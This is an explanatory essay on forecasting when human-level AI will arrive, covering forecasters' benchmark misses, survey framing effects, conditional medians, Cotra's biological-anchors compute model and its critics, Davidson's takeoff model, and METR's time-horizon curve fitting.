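Forecasters can check their predictions of benchmark scores within a year or two. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, they expected the best system to score about 13% by June 2022, but it scored about 50%.

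The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 169 participants, some of them subject experts and others superforecasters. By the time of the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Four of those 38 were about what AI systems could do, and both groups had given low probabilities to what happened.

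| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four outcomes were far from independent, because the same general improvement in language models lay behind all of them. Multiplying the forecast probabilities, which gives about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts, therefore overstates how unlikely the combined result was by their own forecasts. It is fairer to count the outcomes as one big surprise than as four separate failures, but the surprise was about how fast AI was improving, which is what matters here.

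The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. So the tournament is no reason to think that forecasters underestimate technology in general. The errors differed by field, as they did in the forecasts that Albright's panel reviewed.

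The experts did better on the AI questions, but the two groups were about equally accurate across the whole set. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat either a rule that extended the current trend or one that predicted no change. These rules were hard to beat because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and others every month. The experts' median forecast for 2026 was a score of 14% on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. An AI system scored 33% on them.

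A second case is more ambiguous. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey, opened on 20 April 2026, in which a panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any system would reach by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes.

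At 3 hours 6 minutes, AI had made most of the progress expected by December before the survey closed. This does not prove the medians too low, because the result is still short of both. Much of the panel's mistake was about what AI could already do. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic had been using Mythos internally since 24 February, two months before the survey opened. Forecasters outside the companies have to estimate AI's current capabilities before they can forecast its progress.

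### What a benchmark says about an arrival date

A forecaster who underestimated benchmark scores may also have predicted too late a date for human-level AI, depending on how closely she thought the two were connected.

The tournament included a question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. Treat the superforecasters as one person, who gave 1% to Bostrom's affirmation and 2.3% to the Olympiad gold. Once the gold has happened, her probability for the affirmation should be

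P(affirmation | gold) = P(affirmation and gold) / P(gold) ≤ 1% / 2.3% ≈ 43%.

She should move to 43% if she believed that AGI by 2030 was impossible without a gold medal by July 2025, and stay at 1% if she thought the two were unrelated. Her two original numbers are compatible with both views, so we can't work out from the benchmark result alone how far she should have moved. But if she doubted AGI partly because she doubted that AI would soon be good at mathematics, it would be odd for her not to move at all.

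An error of a factor of two in a time-horizon forecast doesn't convert into a definite number of years' error in predicting when an automated coder will arrive. It isn't clear what horizon an automated coder would need, or even that any finite horizon would be enough. The AI Futures Project used time horizons to predict its automated coder's arrival for some time, but came to think the method had huge weaknesses.

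There is little evidence so far that a good record on benchmarks shows whose long-run opinions to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the accuracy of the tournament's forecasters with their views on the risks facing humanity by 2100 and found correlations close to zero. That test was about risks rather than dates, and it used only 38 questions. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030 and will include the one about Bostrom, which is much closer to a test of an arrival date.

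### Every task, or every occupation

AI Impacts describes what seems to be one milestone in two ways in its surveys. *High-level machine intelligence* exists when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labor* exists when unaided machines could perform every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but respondents have put it decades later in all four rounds of the survey.

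| Survey | 50% chance of all tasks by | 50% chance of all occupations by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The first figure for occupations, which puts the 50% point 122 years ahead, comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The next two come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The last occupations figure and all the figures for tasks come from Portfolio.

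The researchers who run the survey say they do not know why the gap exists. If both descriptions refer to the same event, the gap would seem to be a *framing effect*, a difference in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its subject. Mowshowitz, who discusses the 2023 results in *AI Impacts Survey*, points out that respondents might expect people to keep AI out of at least one job. That would explain the gap, but under the definition respondents are supposed to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being acceptable on a jury, and to consider what is feasible rather than what anyone will adopt. Some respondents may have missed this instruction or found it hard to follow.

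The order of the questions may also contribute. Before asking the 2023 respondents about full automation, AI Impacts asked them when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. Someone who has just imagined a machine performing surgery may think of robots and hospitals when asked about "all occupations", while someone asked about "every task" may think mainly of software. This is a guess, but AI Impacts could test it by leaving out the four jobs for half of the sample.

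A reanalysis, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that the tasks result, which gives the earlier date, has had far more coverage than the other result, although the survey's own report gave the two equal prominence. The reanalysis pools both sets of answers from 2023.

| 2023 survey | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
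| Occupations only | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, reanalysed | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The occupations median is 2110 here and 2116 in the original paper. The year 2843 comes from curve fitting rather than directly from respondents' answers. The original method fits a smooth curve to each person's few answers and averages the curves, so the far tail depends largely on the curve's shape. The reanalysis allows more flexible curves and takes the median respondent's probability instead of the mean, which gives less influence to people with extreme views. Its dates therefore differ partly for statistical reasons and partly because it includes both questions. For the same survey, the tasks line gives a 50% chance of AI doing everything by 2047, while the pooled line gives a 20% chance by 2048.

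The trend across the rounds also needs some caution, because part of the movement in dates could come from the change in who answered. In 2016 the researchers wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two conferences, and 21% replied. In 2024 they wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six venues. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the researchers removed people invited by mistake. The researchers also think the survey underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, which publish less research than they used to. And the 2042 figure was 21 months old when AI Impacts published it in September 2026. None of this explains the gap between tasks and occupations, which has appeared in every round.

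Other surveys define the milestone less strictly. One from 2019, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), required machines to do better than the median paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. In an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers, the technology publication Cybernews described AGI as a system that handles a broad range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said it already existed. The sample is too small to tell us much about the profession, but the result shows that "AGI by 2042" can refer to something that some researchers think already exists.

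### Asking for a year or for a probability

A survey can measure the same belief in two ways. With *fixed probabilities*, respondents are given a probability, such as 50%, and estimate how many years it will take for the event to become that likely. With *fixed years*, they are given a number of years, such as forty, and estimate the probability that the event will happen within that time. Respondents with a definite probability curve in mind would give answers that lie on that curve in either format.

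Survey respondents have put AI further off when asked for a probability than when asked for a date. Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, reported after the 2016 round that people asked when AI would have a 50% chance of arriving gave a median of 40 years, but people asked for the chance within 40 years gave a median of 30% rather than 50%.

This is probably because most people have no probability curve in mind and construct one when asked. Asking for the year when the chance reaches 50% more or less assumes that such a year exists, and encourages people to think of a plausible arrival date. Asking for a probability reminds them that the event may not happen, and a cautious person can answer with a low number. Neither method is obviously correct. AI Impacts uses both, so its published medians combine conflicting answers.

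Something similar may be happening in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The experts' median forecast was that the 80% time horizon would rise from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That is 1.18 doublings in a little over eight months, or about seven months per doubling. At that rate, the horizon would pass 8 hours in autumn 2027. When the institute asked the panel which year AI would reach 8 hours, the experts' median answer was 2030. The superforecasters' was 2028, which is closer to their own trend.

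The experts may really expect progress to slow sharply after 2026. Or people may extend a trend when asked "how long by December?" but pick a date that feels distant enough for a full day's work when asked "in which year?" A forecaster can check for this by answering both questions and seeing whether her answers fit on one curve. If they don't, the gap between them is a rough measure of how unsettled her opinion is.

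### If it happens at all

The panel's dates for AGI are easy to misread because they are conditional and use a demanding definition. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Experts gave a median 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, their median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

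It is tempting to report this as "experts expect AGI by 2050", but the 2050 is a *conditional* median. It leaves out every future in which the panel does not agree before 2100. To put those futures back, multiply by 0.8:

- by 2039, 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050, 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065, 0.8 × 75% = 60%

The unconditional median is the date by which the total probability of AGI reaches 50%. The conditional curve reaches 62.5% on that date, because 50 / 80 = 0.625. This is halfway between 50% and 75%, so if the curve is roughly straight between 2050 and 2065, the date is 2057 or 2058. The adjustment moves the median seven or eight years later, and it moves dates in the tail much more. The total does not reach 90% by 2100, because it is only 80% for the whole century.

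These calculations multiply the panel's median answers as if one person had given them both, which can misstate the median expert's overall forecast. For example, if three experts give AGI before 2100 chances of 95%, 80% and 30%, and give its arrival by 2050, assuming it comes this century, chances of 20%, 50% and 90% respectively, the medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' overall chances by 2050 are 19%, 40% and 27%, with a median of 27%. The shortcut works when the people who think AGI most likely also expect it soonest. If the expert who answered 95% had also answered 90%, and the one who answered 30% had also answered 20%, the overall chances would be about 86%, 40% and 6%, with a median of 40%. That pairing seems more natural for AI, so 40% is probably not far off, but confirming it would require the individual answers.

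The experts were also predicting their colleagues' opinions, which complicates the results. An expert might be sure that AGI will exist by 2040 but think that most of the panel won't admit it until 2045. Using the panel's opinion to settle the question avoids the need for a perfect test of AGI, but the forecasts are then about when the panel will agree that AGI exists, which could be before or after it does. The institute revised an early report on the panel after readers pointed out that it had misinterpreted a similar question, in which panelists predicted how the panel would judge AI progress.

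The AI Impacts figures assume that science continues without major disruption, but not that the milestone arrives. The 2042 from December 2024 therefore corresponds more closely to the panel's 2057 or 2058 than to its 2050, even though "every task" includes physical work, which the panel's definition leaves out. It is strange that the broader milestone has a date fifteen years earlier. Both the respondents and the questions were different, and we can't tell from the published medians how much each contributed to the difference.

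### If nobody slows it down

Since August 2026, all of the AI Futures Project's forecasts have been conditional on AI progressing at the fastest technically feasible pace. The group thought this more informative than trying to allow for every possible degree of slowdown, which is sensible given that its model is about chips, algorithms and researchers. Differences between its forecasts from before and after August may therefore partly reflect a change in the question.

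To get the overall chance of arrival from this forecast, a reader also needs the chance of a slowdown and the chance of arrival despite one. The panel's AGI date required only one extra number, the 80%. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance of arrival by some date without a serious slowdown, a 30% chance of a serious slowdown, and a 20% chance of arrival by that date if the slowdown happens, the overall chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%.

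That calculation assumes that a slowdown is equally likely however fast the technology could go, which is doubtful, because governments and companies have more reason to step in when AI is advancing quickly. The reader in the earlier example cut a 50% chance of arrival before 2028 to about 37%, to allow for a one-in-four chance of a slowdown that would rule it out. If the chance of a slowdown is instead 40% in futures where AI would otherwise arrive before 2028, and 10% in the others, it still averages one in four, but the plain chance of arrival before 2028 drops to 0.5 × 60% = 30%.

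## How is an arrival date worked out from a compute forecast?

A compute forecast calculates an arrival date, whereas the surveys in the last section ask people for one. The forecaster projects how much computing power developers will be able to put into training an AI system, guesses how much the milestone requires, and finds the year when the first figure overtakes the second. The method's main attraction is that researchers have measured most of the inputs, though not how much computing power the milestone requires. Uncertainty about that number alone can spread the date over a decade.

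### The calculation

The forecaster calculates training compute by multiplying the money a leading company will spend on chips by the computing speed a dollar buys and the length of the training run. She then multiplies training compute by the gain from better algorithms to get effective compute. The yearly growth rates multiply too, so if training compute grows 5x a year and algorithms improve 3x a year, effective compute grows 15x a year.

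The rest is easier in powers of ten:

years = (log₁₀ of compute needed − log₁₀ of compute available) / log₁₀ of yearly growth

Suppose, for illustration, that a company can use 5 × 10^26 operations in its largest training run, and the milestone needs between 10^30 and 10^36. The base-10 logarithm of 5 × 10^26 is 26.7, so the company is between 3.3 and 9.3 powers of ten short. If its compute grows 15x a year, or 1.18 powers of ten, it closes the gap in 2.8 to 7.9 years, and slower growth would take longer.

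| Growth in training compute | Growth from algorithms | Combined | Years to 10^30 | Years to 10^36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 3x | 15x | 2.8 | 7.9 |
| 3.6x | 3x | 10.8x | 3.2 | 9.0 |
| 2x | 3x | 6x | 4.2 | 12.0 |
| 5x | 1.3x | 6.5x | 4.1 | 11.4 |
| 2x | 1.3x | 2.6x | 8.0 | 22.4 |

The starting point hardly matters. If the company's largest run is twice as big as the forecaster thinks, the first row's dates move by about three months. The requirement and the growth rate matter a great deal. Over these ranges they matter about equally, because the longer gap is 2.8 times the shorter one and the fastest growth rate, in powers of ten a year, is 2.8 times the slowest.

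A forecaster can check her estimate of the growth rate against new data every year. She can confirm the compute requirement only when a system reaches the milestone, although each larger system that falls short rules out some of the lower guesses. An error in the requirement moves the date less when compute grows faster. If compute grows 2.6x a year, being wrong about the requirement by a factor of ten moves the date by 2.4 years, but at 15x a year it moves the date by about ten months.

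### Taking the requirement from the brain

Forecasters usually guess the compute requirement by comparing AI with the human brain, the one thing known to have human-level intelligence. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, traces the method to the roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind. They estimated how many operations the brain performs each second and when computers would match that rate. In 1988 Moravec predicted human-level AI in 2010, and in 1999 he changed this to 2040. In about 2000, Kurzweil and Legg each predicted it would arrive in the late 2020s.

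Moravec estimated that matching the human brain would take roughly 10^13 operations a second. He scaled up from the retina, whose computations scientists understood better than those of any other part of the nervous system. He forecast the hardware well, and supercomputers had passed that speed by 2010. He was wrong that this would be enough for human-level AI, which had not arrived by then.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, took up the method in 2020. She asked how much computing it takes to *train* a brain, whereas Moravec had asked how much it takes to run one. Her milestone was a "transformative model", a single AI system whose many copies would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. When she posted her *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the numbers were very much in flux and asked people not to pass the main graphics around.

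Cotra used six estimates of how much computing trained the human brain, because there is no single answer. She called them biological anchors and gave each a weight. Epoch AI lists them in a guide to the report. The figures assume 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | What it assumes training takes | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
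| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-like network that gets feedback within 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-like processing power, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
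| Evolution | Everything that nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The last 10% covers the possibility that all six are much too low.

The horizon in the neural network anchors is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change to the system made it better or worse. In a true-or-false quiz that might be the time it takes to read one sentence. In running a business it could be years. For these anchors,

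training compute = operations per second of experience × seconds per data point × number of data points.

Cotra based the first factor on the brain and estimated the third from how much more data larger networks need. She had little evidence for the second, which could be anywhere from one second to a billion seconds, and called it her largest source of uncertainty.

She gave the lifetime anchor a low weight for two reasons. Early engineered designs tend to be less efficient than nature's. The anchor also implied a substantial chance that a training run the size of the one for AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 StarCraft-playing system, would already have produced transformative AI.

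For the other half of the calculation, Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve about every 2.5 years, and that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. She expected spending on the largest training run to rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. Between 2025 and that limit, the three trends together multiply the run's compute, adjusted for better algorithms, by 2.4 to 2.6 each year.

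Cotra's model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. The simple formula gives 2050, close to her median. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations to train in 2020, and the middle of Cotra's weighted range is roughly twelve powers of ten higher. Growth of 2.5x a year would close that gap in 30 years. The match is partly luck, since the formula leaves out both the early burst of spending and the later limits on it.

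### The objection to biological anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, thought the whole approach was a mistake and expected AI much sooner. *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's 2022 essay on the dispute, notes that Yudkowsky rarely gave numbers but had once, not entirely seriously, offered even odds on 2030.

Yudkowsky argues that brains and computers use resources in different ways. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year in which a computer could draw 20 watts, because we know enough about how each uses energy to see that the comparison is useless. He thinks that brains and AI systems use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because we know less about it. Adding more anchors doesn't help if none of them is related to how the first human-level AI will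 work.

He also thought an estimate based on the methods of 2020 was likely to be too high for 2040. The compute required depends on how much researchers know about building minds, and by then they will know more and may have found a completely different approach.

Cotra's defenders largely accept this last point. Training one enormous model is a crude way to build AI, so by the time a company can afford it, somebody will probably have done it or found a cheaper way. That date is therefore a soft upper limit on when AI will arrive. For this reason, Cotra thought her model probably underestimated the chance of AI arriving by distant dates. She thought it probably overestimated the chance in the near future, because a company that could afford the computing might still lack the data or run into regulation.

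Yudkowsky answered that an upper limit is valid only if the crude method works. In 2021 he suspected that it wouldn't, and that a GPT-style system scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Holden Karnofsky, defending the report for Open Philanthropy, thought something not too different from GPT would probably be enough, given decades of further innovation. Their real disagreement was about whether deep learning would continue to work.

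In his 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander finds that progress has so far remained mostly smooth and measurable, with no new paradigm of the kind he took Yudkowsky to be predicting. But Yudkowsky's broader reasoning was that AI would come before 2050, either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because researchers found something better. Alexander thinks this was basically right, though deep learning turned out to be what worked. Human-level AI hasn't arrived, so the method Yudkowsky attacked could still fail at the last step, as Moravec's did.

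Alexander also reports that the odder anchors made little difference. The very high and very low ones roughly cancel out, and keeping only a brain-like network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. That partly answers the complaint that counting the computations of ancient worms is absurd, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's objection, which applies to the remaining anchor too.

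Cotra's horizons are about feedback during training, and a system trained on short feedback may go on to manage long tasks. Success on METR's tests therefore doesn't show which of her horizons is right. This weakens one of Alexander's tests of the anchors, in which he rules out the short horizon because AI systems can already do tasks that take people seconds.

### How the dates moved

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median from 2050 to about 2040. Her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her most important change was to lower the requirement. She had been picturing a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can do, including scientific research. She now thought automating most of AI research would be enough, since the resulting systems could help build the rest. The lower requirement also made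 training with short feedback more plausible, because programmers can test code quickly.

She also found that she had underestimated how much computing a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. At her growth rates, an error of that size changes the arrival date by only about two and a half years.

DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 moved the model the other way. It found that, to make the best use of a given amount of computing, training data should grow in proportion to the network's number of parameters, N, whereas Cotra had estimated that the data needed grows in proportion to N^0.8. Because she had fixed the size of the network by comparison with the brain, the finding raised her estimate of the computing required. Readers found that odd, since Chinchilla had shown developers how to get better results from the same computing, which should bring AI closer. The higher requirement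 makes sense only to someone who is confident that the network must be about the size of a brain.

By 2026, there was enough data to check the growth rates. Alexander compares Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions with figures from Epoch AI, which combine records from 2020 to 2025 with companies' plans for the next few years. The forecasters had expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year. Epoch's figure is 10.7x, made up of 3.6x from training compute and 3.0x from algorithms. (The two 3.6s are a coincidence.)

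They were close on spending and on the price of computing, so they roughly foresaw the boom in data centres. Their worst mistake was to expect algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, when the measured gain was 200%. In powers of ten, this mistake accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall. They also made a smaller error by not accounting for longer training runs.

Under the simple formula, growth of 10.7x a year covers the twelve powers of ten between GPT-3 and the middle of Cotra's range in less than twelve years. That gives an arrival date of early 2032 instead of 2050, with the same compute requirement.

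### Adding the effect of AI on research

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, extended Cotra's model in 2023 to include AI speeding up its own arrival, which hers left out. In his model, AI systems take over economic tasks gradually, from the easiest to the hardest. As they become more useful, they attract investment and do some of the work of improving chips and algorithms, so the next systems arrive sooner.

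The model therefore needs two thresholds, the effective compute required to automate all cognitive work and the amount required to automate 20% of it. Davidson's central guess was that the second is a ten-thousandth of the first. He measures takeoff speed by the time between reaching the two. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports a median of 2045 for full automation and 3.6 years for takeoff, with the takeoff figure assuming that full automation happens before 2100. Both medians come from many runs of the model with randomly drawn inputs. Other accounts put the model's date at 2040 or 2043, so "Davidson's date" needs a note identifying the version it comes from.

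GATE, a later model from Epoch AI, also includes this feedback. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, both models took their training requirement from the same kind of reasoning as Cotra's. An error in the brain comparison would therefore affect all three, so if they agreed on a date, that would not be three independent pieces of evidence.

John Crox updated Davidson's inputs in 2025, changing them one at a time, which shows how far each one moved the arrival date. He started from a version that gave 2040. Epoch's faster growth rates moved the date to late 2034. He then went back to the old rates and changed the compute requirement. He judged that AI systems of late 2024, at about 10^27 effective operations, could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. From that starting point, he used Davidson's model to calculate the compute needed for full automation and got 2 × 10^32, down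 from 10^36. This change alone moved the date to 2032. The two changes together gave late 2028.

Crox's fast, central and slow scenarios give arrival dates from 2026 to 2035, with an average of about 2030. Alexander credits that date to Epoch's numbers, but those account for less than half of the change. The rest depended on the 2.5% figure, which Crox admits is hard to ground in data. He considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible.

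In the same exercise, going from 10^27 to 2 × 10^32 is an increase of 5.3 powers of ten, which the simple formula says would take 13 years at the original growth rate of about 2.5x a year. Davidson's model gets there in about eight years because the feedback speeds up growth along the way. A forecaster who doubts that automated research will speed up growth much should therefore expect later dates than this model gives, even if she accepts all its measurements.

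### How fast do algorithms improve?

Cotra said she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of her model. Her main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained well-known image-recognition systems released between 2012 and 2019. They measured how much computing each needed to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. By 2019 the best one needed 44 times less, so the computing required had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7x a year. Cotra also had a summary of Grace's earlier study of six fields, in which halving times ranged from 13 to 36 months.

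She chose a slower rate than Hernandez and Brown had found. She reasoned that researchers had been working directly on image benchmarks, while nobody could yet practise on a transformative model. Progress on such a model would have to come from other work, and might depend on solving several separate problems. Her reasoning was sensible, but it moved her further from the right answer. Alexander explains this by arguing that matching AlexNet was an easy target for which researchers had already found most of the savings. Later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks, and frontier systems work on the hard ones.

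Epoch's estimate of 3x a year, or a halving every seven or eight months, deserves some of the same suspicion. The first row of the earlier table would become 2.2 to 6.3 years if the true figure for the milestone were 6x, and 3.6 to 10.0 years if it were 1.7x.

A forecaster also can't compare Cotra's requirements directly with the size of a 2026 training run, because the requirements assume 2020 algorithms. If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, one operation in 2026 does as much as 729 did in 2020, and a run of 5 × 10^26 operations is equivalent to about 3.6 × 10^29 with 2020 algorithms. That is already above the lifetime anchor's median of 10^28, and no transformative model has appeared, so even the small weight Cotra gave that anchor now looks too high. The short-horizon anchor's median is still about 270 times larger than the adjusted run.

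Two critics had noticed the weakness early. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that a complicated-looking model could depend on one or two rough guesses. His main example was Moore's Law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, which turned out not to be the problem, but he also mentioned that the algorithm forecast relied on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the model was overconfident because Cotra had used single values instead of distributions for the price of computing and for algorithmic progress.

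Cotra could have made Hobbhahn's change by, for example, giving a 20% chance to effective compute growing 10x a year. At that rate, the twelve powers of ten take twelve years, so about half of the arrivals come by 2032. The overall chance of arrival by then would have been roughly 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%, nearly double her 10%. Her median would have moved much less. Fixing an input can therefore cause the most error in the chance of early arrival, which is what people preparing for AI most need to know.

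### Training compute is only part of the computing

The calculation also assumes that a company puts a steady share of its computing into its largest training run. Companies also use chips for experiments, smaller models and serving customers. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, is estimated to have cost about $400 million to train, about 6% of the roughly $7 billion OpenAI spent on computing in 2024. A company in that position could make its next run ten times larger without buying more chips, or double its spending without making the run any larger.

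Since 2024, developers have also improved results by letting models do more computing while they answer a question. Alexander dates a jump in the growth of time horizons to this change. Cotra's model has no separate input for this extra computing. A forecaster can count the gains as algorithmic progress, but then the algorithm figure combines several kinds of improvement, and its past growth is a less reliable guide to its future growth.

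### What if compute growth slows?

Recent growth rates can't continue for ever. Crox estimates that spending on training has been rising about 2.5x a year, and that a dollar buys 35–60% more computing each year. He calculates that at this pace, each leading company would need to spend hundreds of billions of dollars soon after 2030 on the data centres for one generation of models, and about as much again to serve customers. He thinks they would hesitate to spend that much unless human-level AI seemed very close. If spending stopped growing, better chips alone would raise training compute by only about 1.5x a year. With algorithms still improving 3x a year, the illustrative dates would be 5 to 14 years away instead of 3 to 8.

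Ord, whose median is 2038, argued in July 2026 that some of the early growth came from sources that run out. Companies moved existing chip-making capacity to AI, which they can do only once, and new factories take years to build. The supply of human writing is also limited, and each year's new books and papers add little to the text already used to train models.

Slower compute growth would probably slow algorithmic progress too, since researchers need chips to test their ideas and money to hire colleagues. Crox assumed that algorithmic progress would slow by half as much as compute growth. Under that assumption, if compute growth falls from 5x to 2x, algorithmic progress falls from 3x to about 2.2x. The illustrative range is then 5.1 to 14.5 years, compared with 4.2 to 12.0 years if algorithmic progress stays at 3x.

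When the slowdown starts matters as much as how severe it is. Suppose growth continues at 15x a year for four more years and then compute growth drops to 2x. If the milestone needs 10^30, AI arrives in 2.8 years, before the slowdown begins. If it needs 10^36, the slowdown delays arrival from 7.9 years to 9.9. A later slowdown therefore stretches the late part of the distribution without changing the early part. The chance of arrival in any one year should also fall once growth slows, so a forecaster who expects a slowdown should not shift her whole range later.

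Crox's slowdown around 2030, however, depends on what companies will be willing to pay, and they will be willing to pay more if the previous generation of models has earned a great deal. Cotra came to think she had been wrong to project spending and research as simple trends, because profitable AI products would encourage companies to invest more. AI that does part of the research could also make up for slower growth in computing, as it does in Davidson's model.

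Earlier compute forecasts have a mixed record. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* reported growth in training compute that Epoch AI later judged too fast, and there is evidence that the trend was already breaking when OpenAI published it. Cotra's forecast that spending would rise quickly and then grow more slowly came much closer. Both forecasts covered the part of the calculation that is easiest to measure. Even with a perfect forecast of computing power, Cotra's lowest and highest anchors would still have been thirteen powers of ten apart, a gap that would take more than twelve years to cover at Epoch's growth rate.

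## Why do models fitted to the same data give different dates?

A forecaster who distrusts comparisons with the brain can start from what AI systems already do. Forecasts of this kind usually extend the trend in METR's time horizons, but they still give different dates. Thomas Kwa, one of the researchers behind the measure, explains in a METR note on its limitations that changing one setting in the AI Futures Project's model can move the forecast date of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050. The setting controls how quickly the growth of time horizons speeds up, and there is little data on that.

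To get a date, a forecaster has to turn passes and failures into a horizon for each AI system, draw a trend through the horizons, and decide how long a horizon the milestone needs. Reasonable people disagree at every step, but disagreements about the later steps change the date more.

### From passes and failures to a horizon

METR fits its curve to results on about 230 tasks, and an AI system usually attempts each one eight times. METR assumes that the system's chance of success on a task that takes people a time t is

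p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))).

The 50% horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h. The slope β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most likely, giving less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar tasks. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. These figures imply a β of about 0.6. The formula then gives it a 66% chance of success on a four-hour task and 98% on a one-minute task.

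Nothing about AI requires a logistic curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to a set of mathematical puzzles, calls it a convenient form and not a description of how an AI's reasoning gets worse on harder problems. The choice of curve affects the estimate because strong systems occasionally fail very easy tasks. A steep logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability, so a few of them flatten the fitted curve, which tends to move the 50% point to longer tasks.

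METR tested this in a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions by changing the Opus 4.6 data so that the system passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This imaginary system was strictly better than the real one, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

The note also tries other changes to the analysis.

| Change | Effect on the 50% horizon |
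|---|---|
| Different selection of tasks | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |
| Another reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower for recent systems |
| Private tasks only | Opus 4.6 drops to 7 h 11 min; most other systems change by 5–10% |
| Correction for errors in human times | Perhaps 30% lower for the leading systems, but anywhere from 0 to 60% is possible |

Opus 4.6's result fell so much without the public tasks because it had done very well on five machine learning problems called RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the system on any of the public tasks. METR suspects that the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can move the result.

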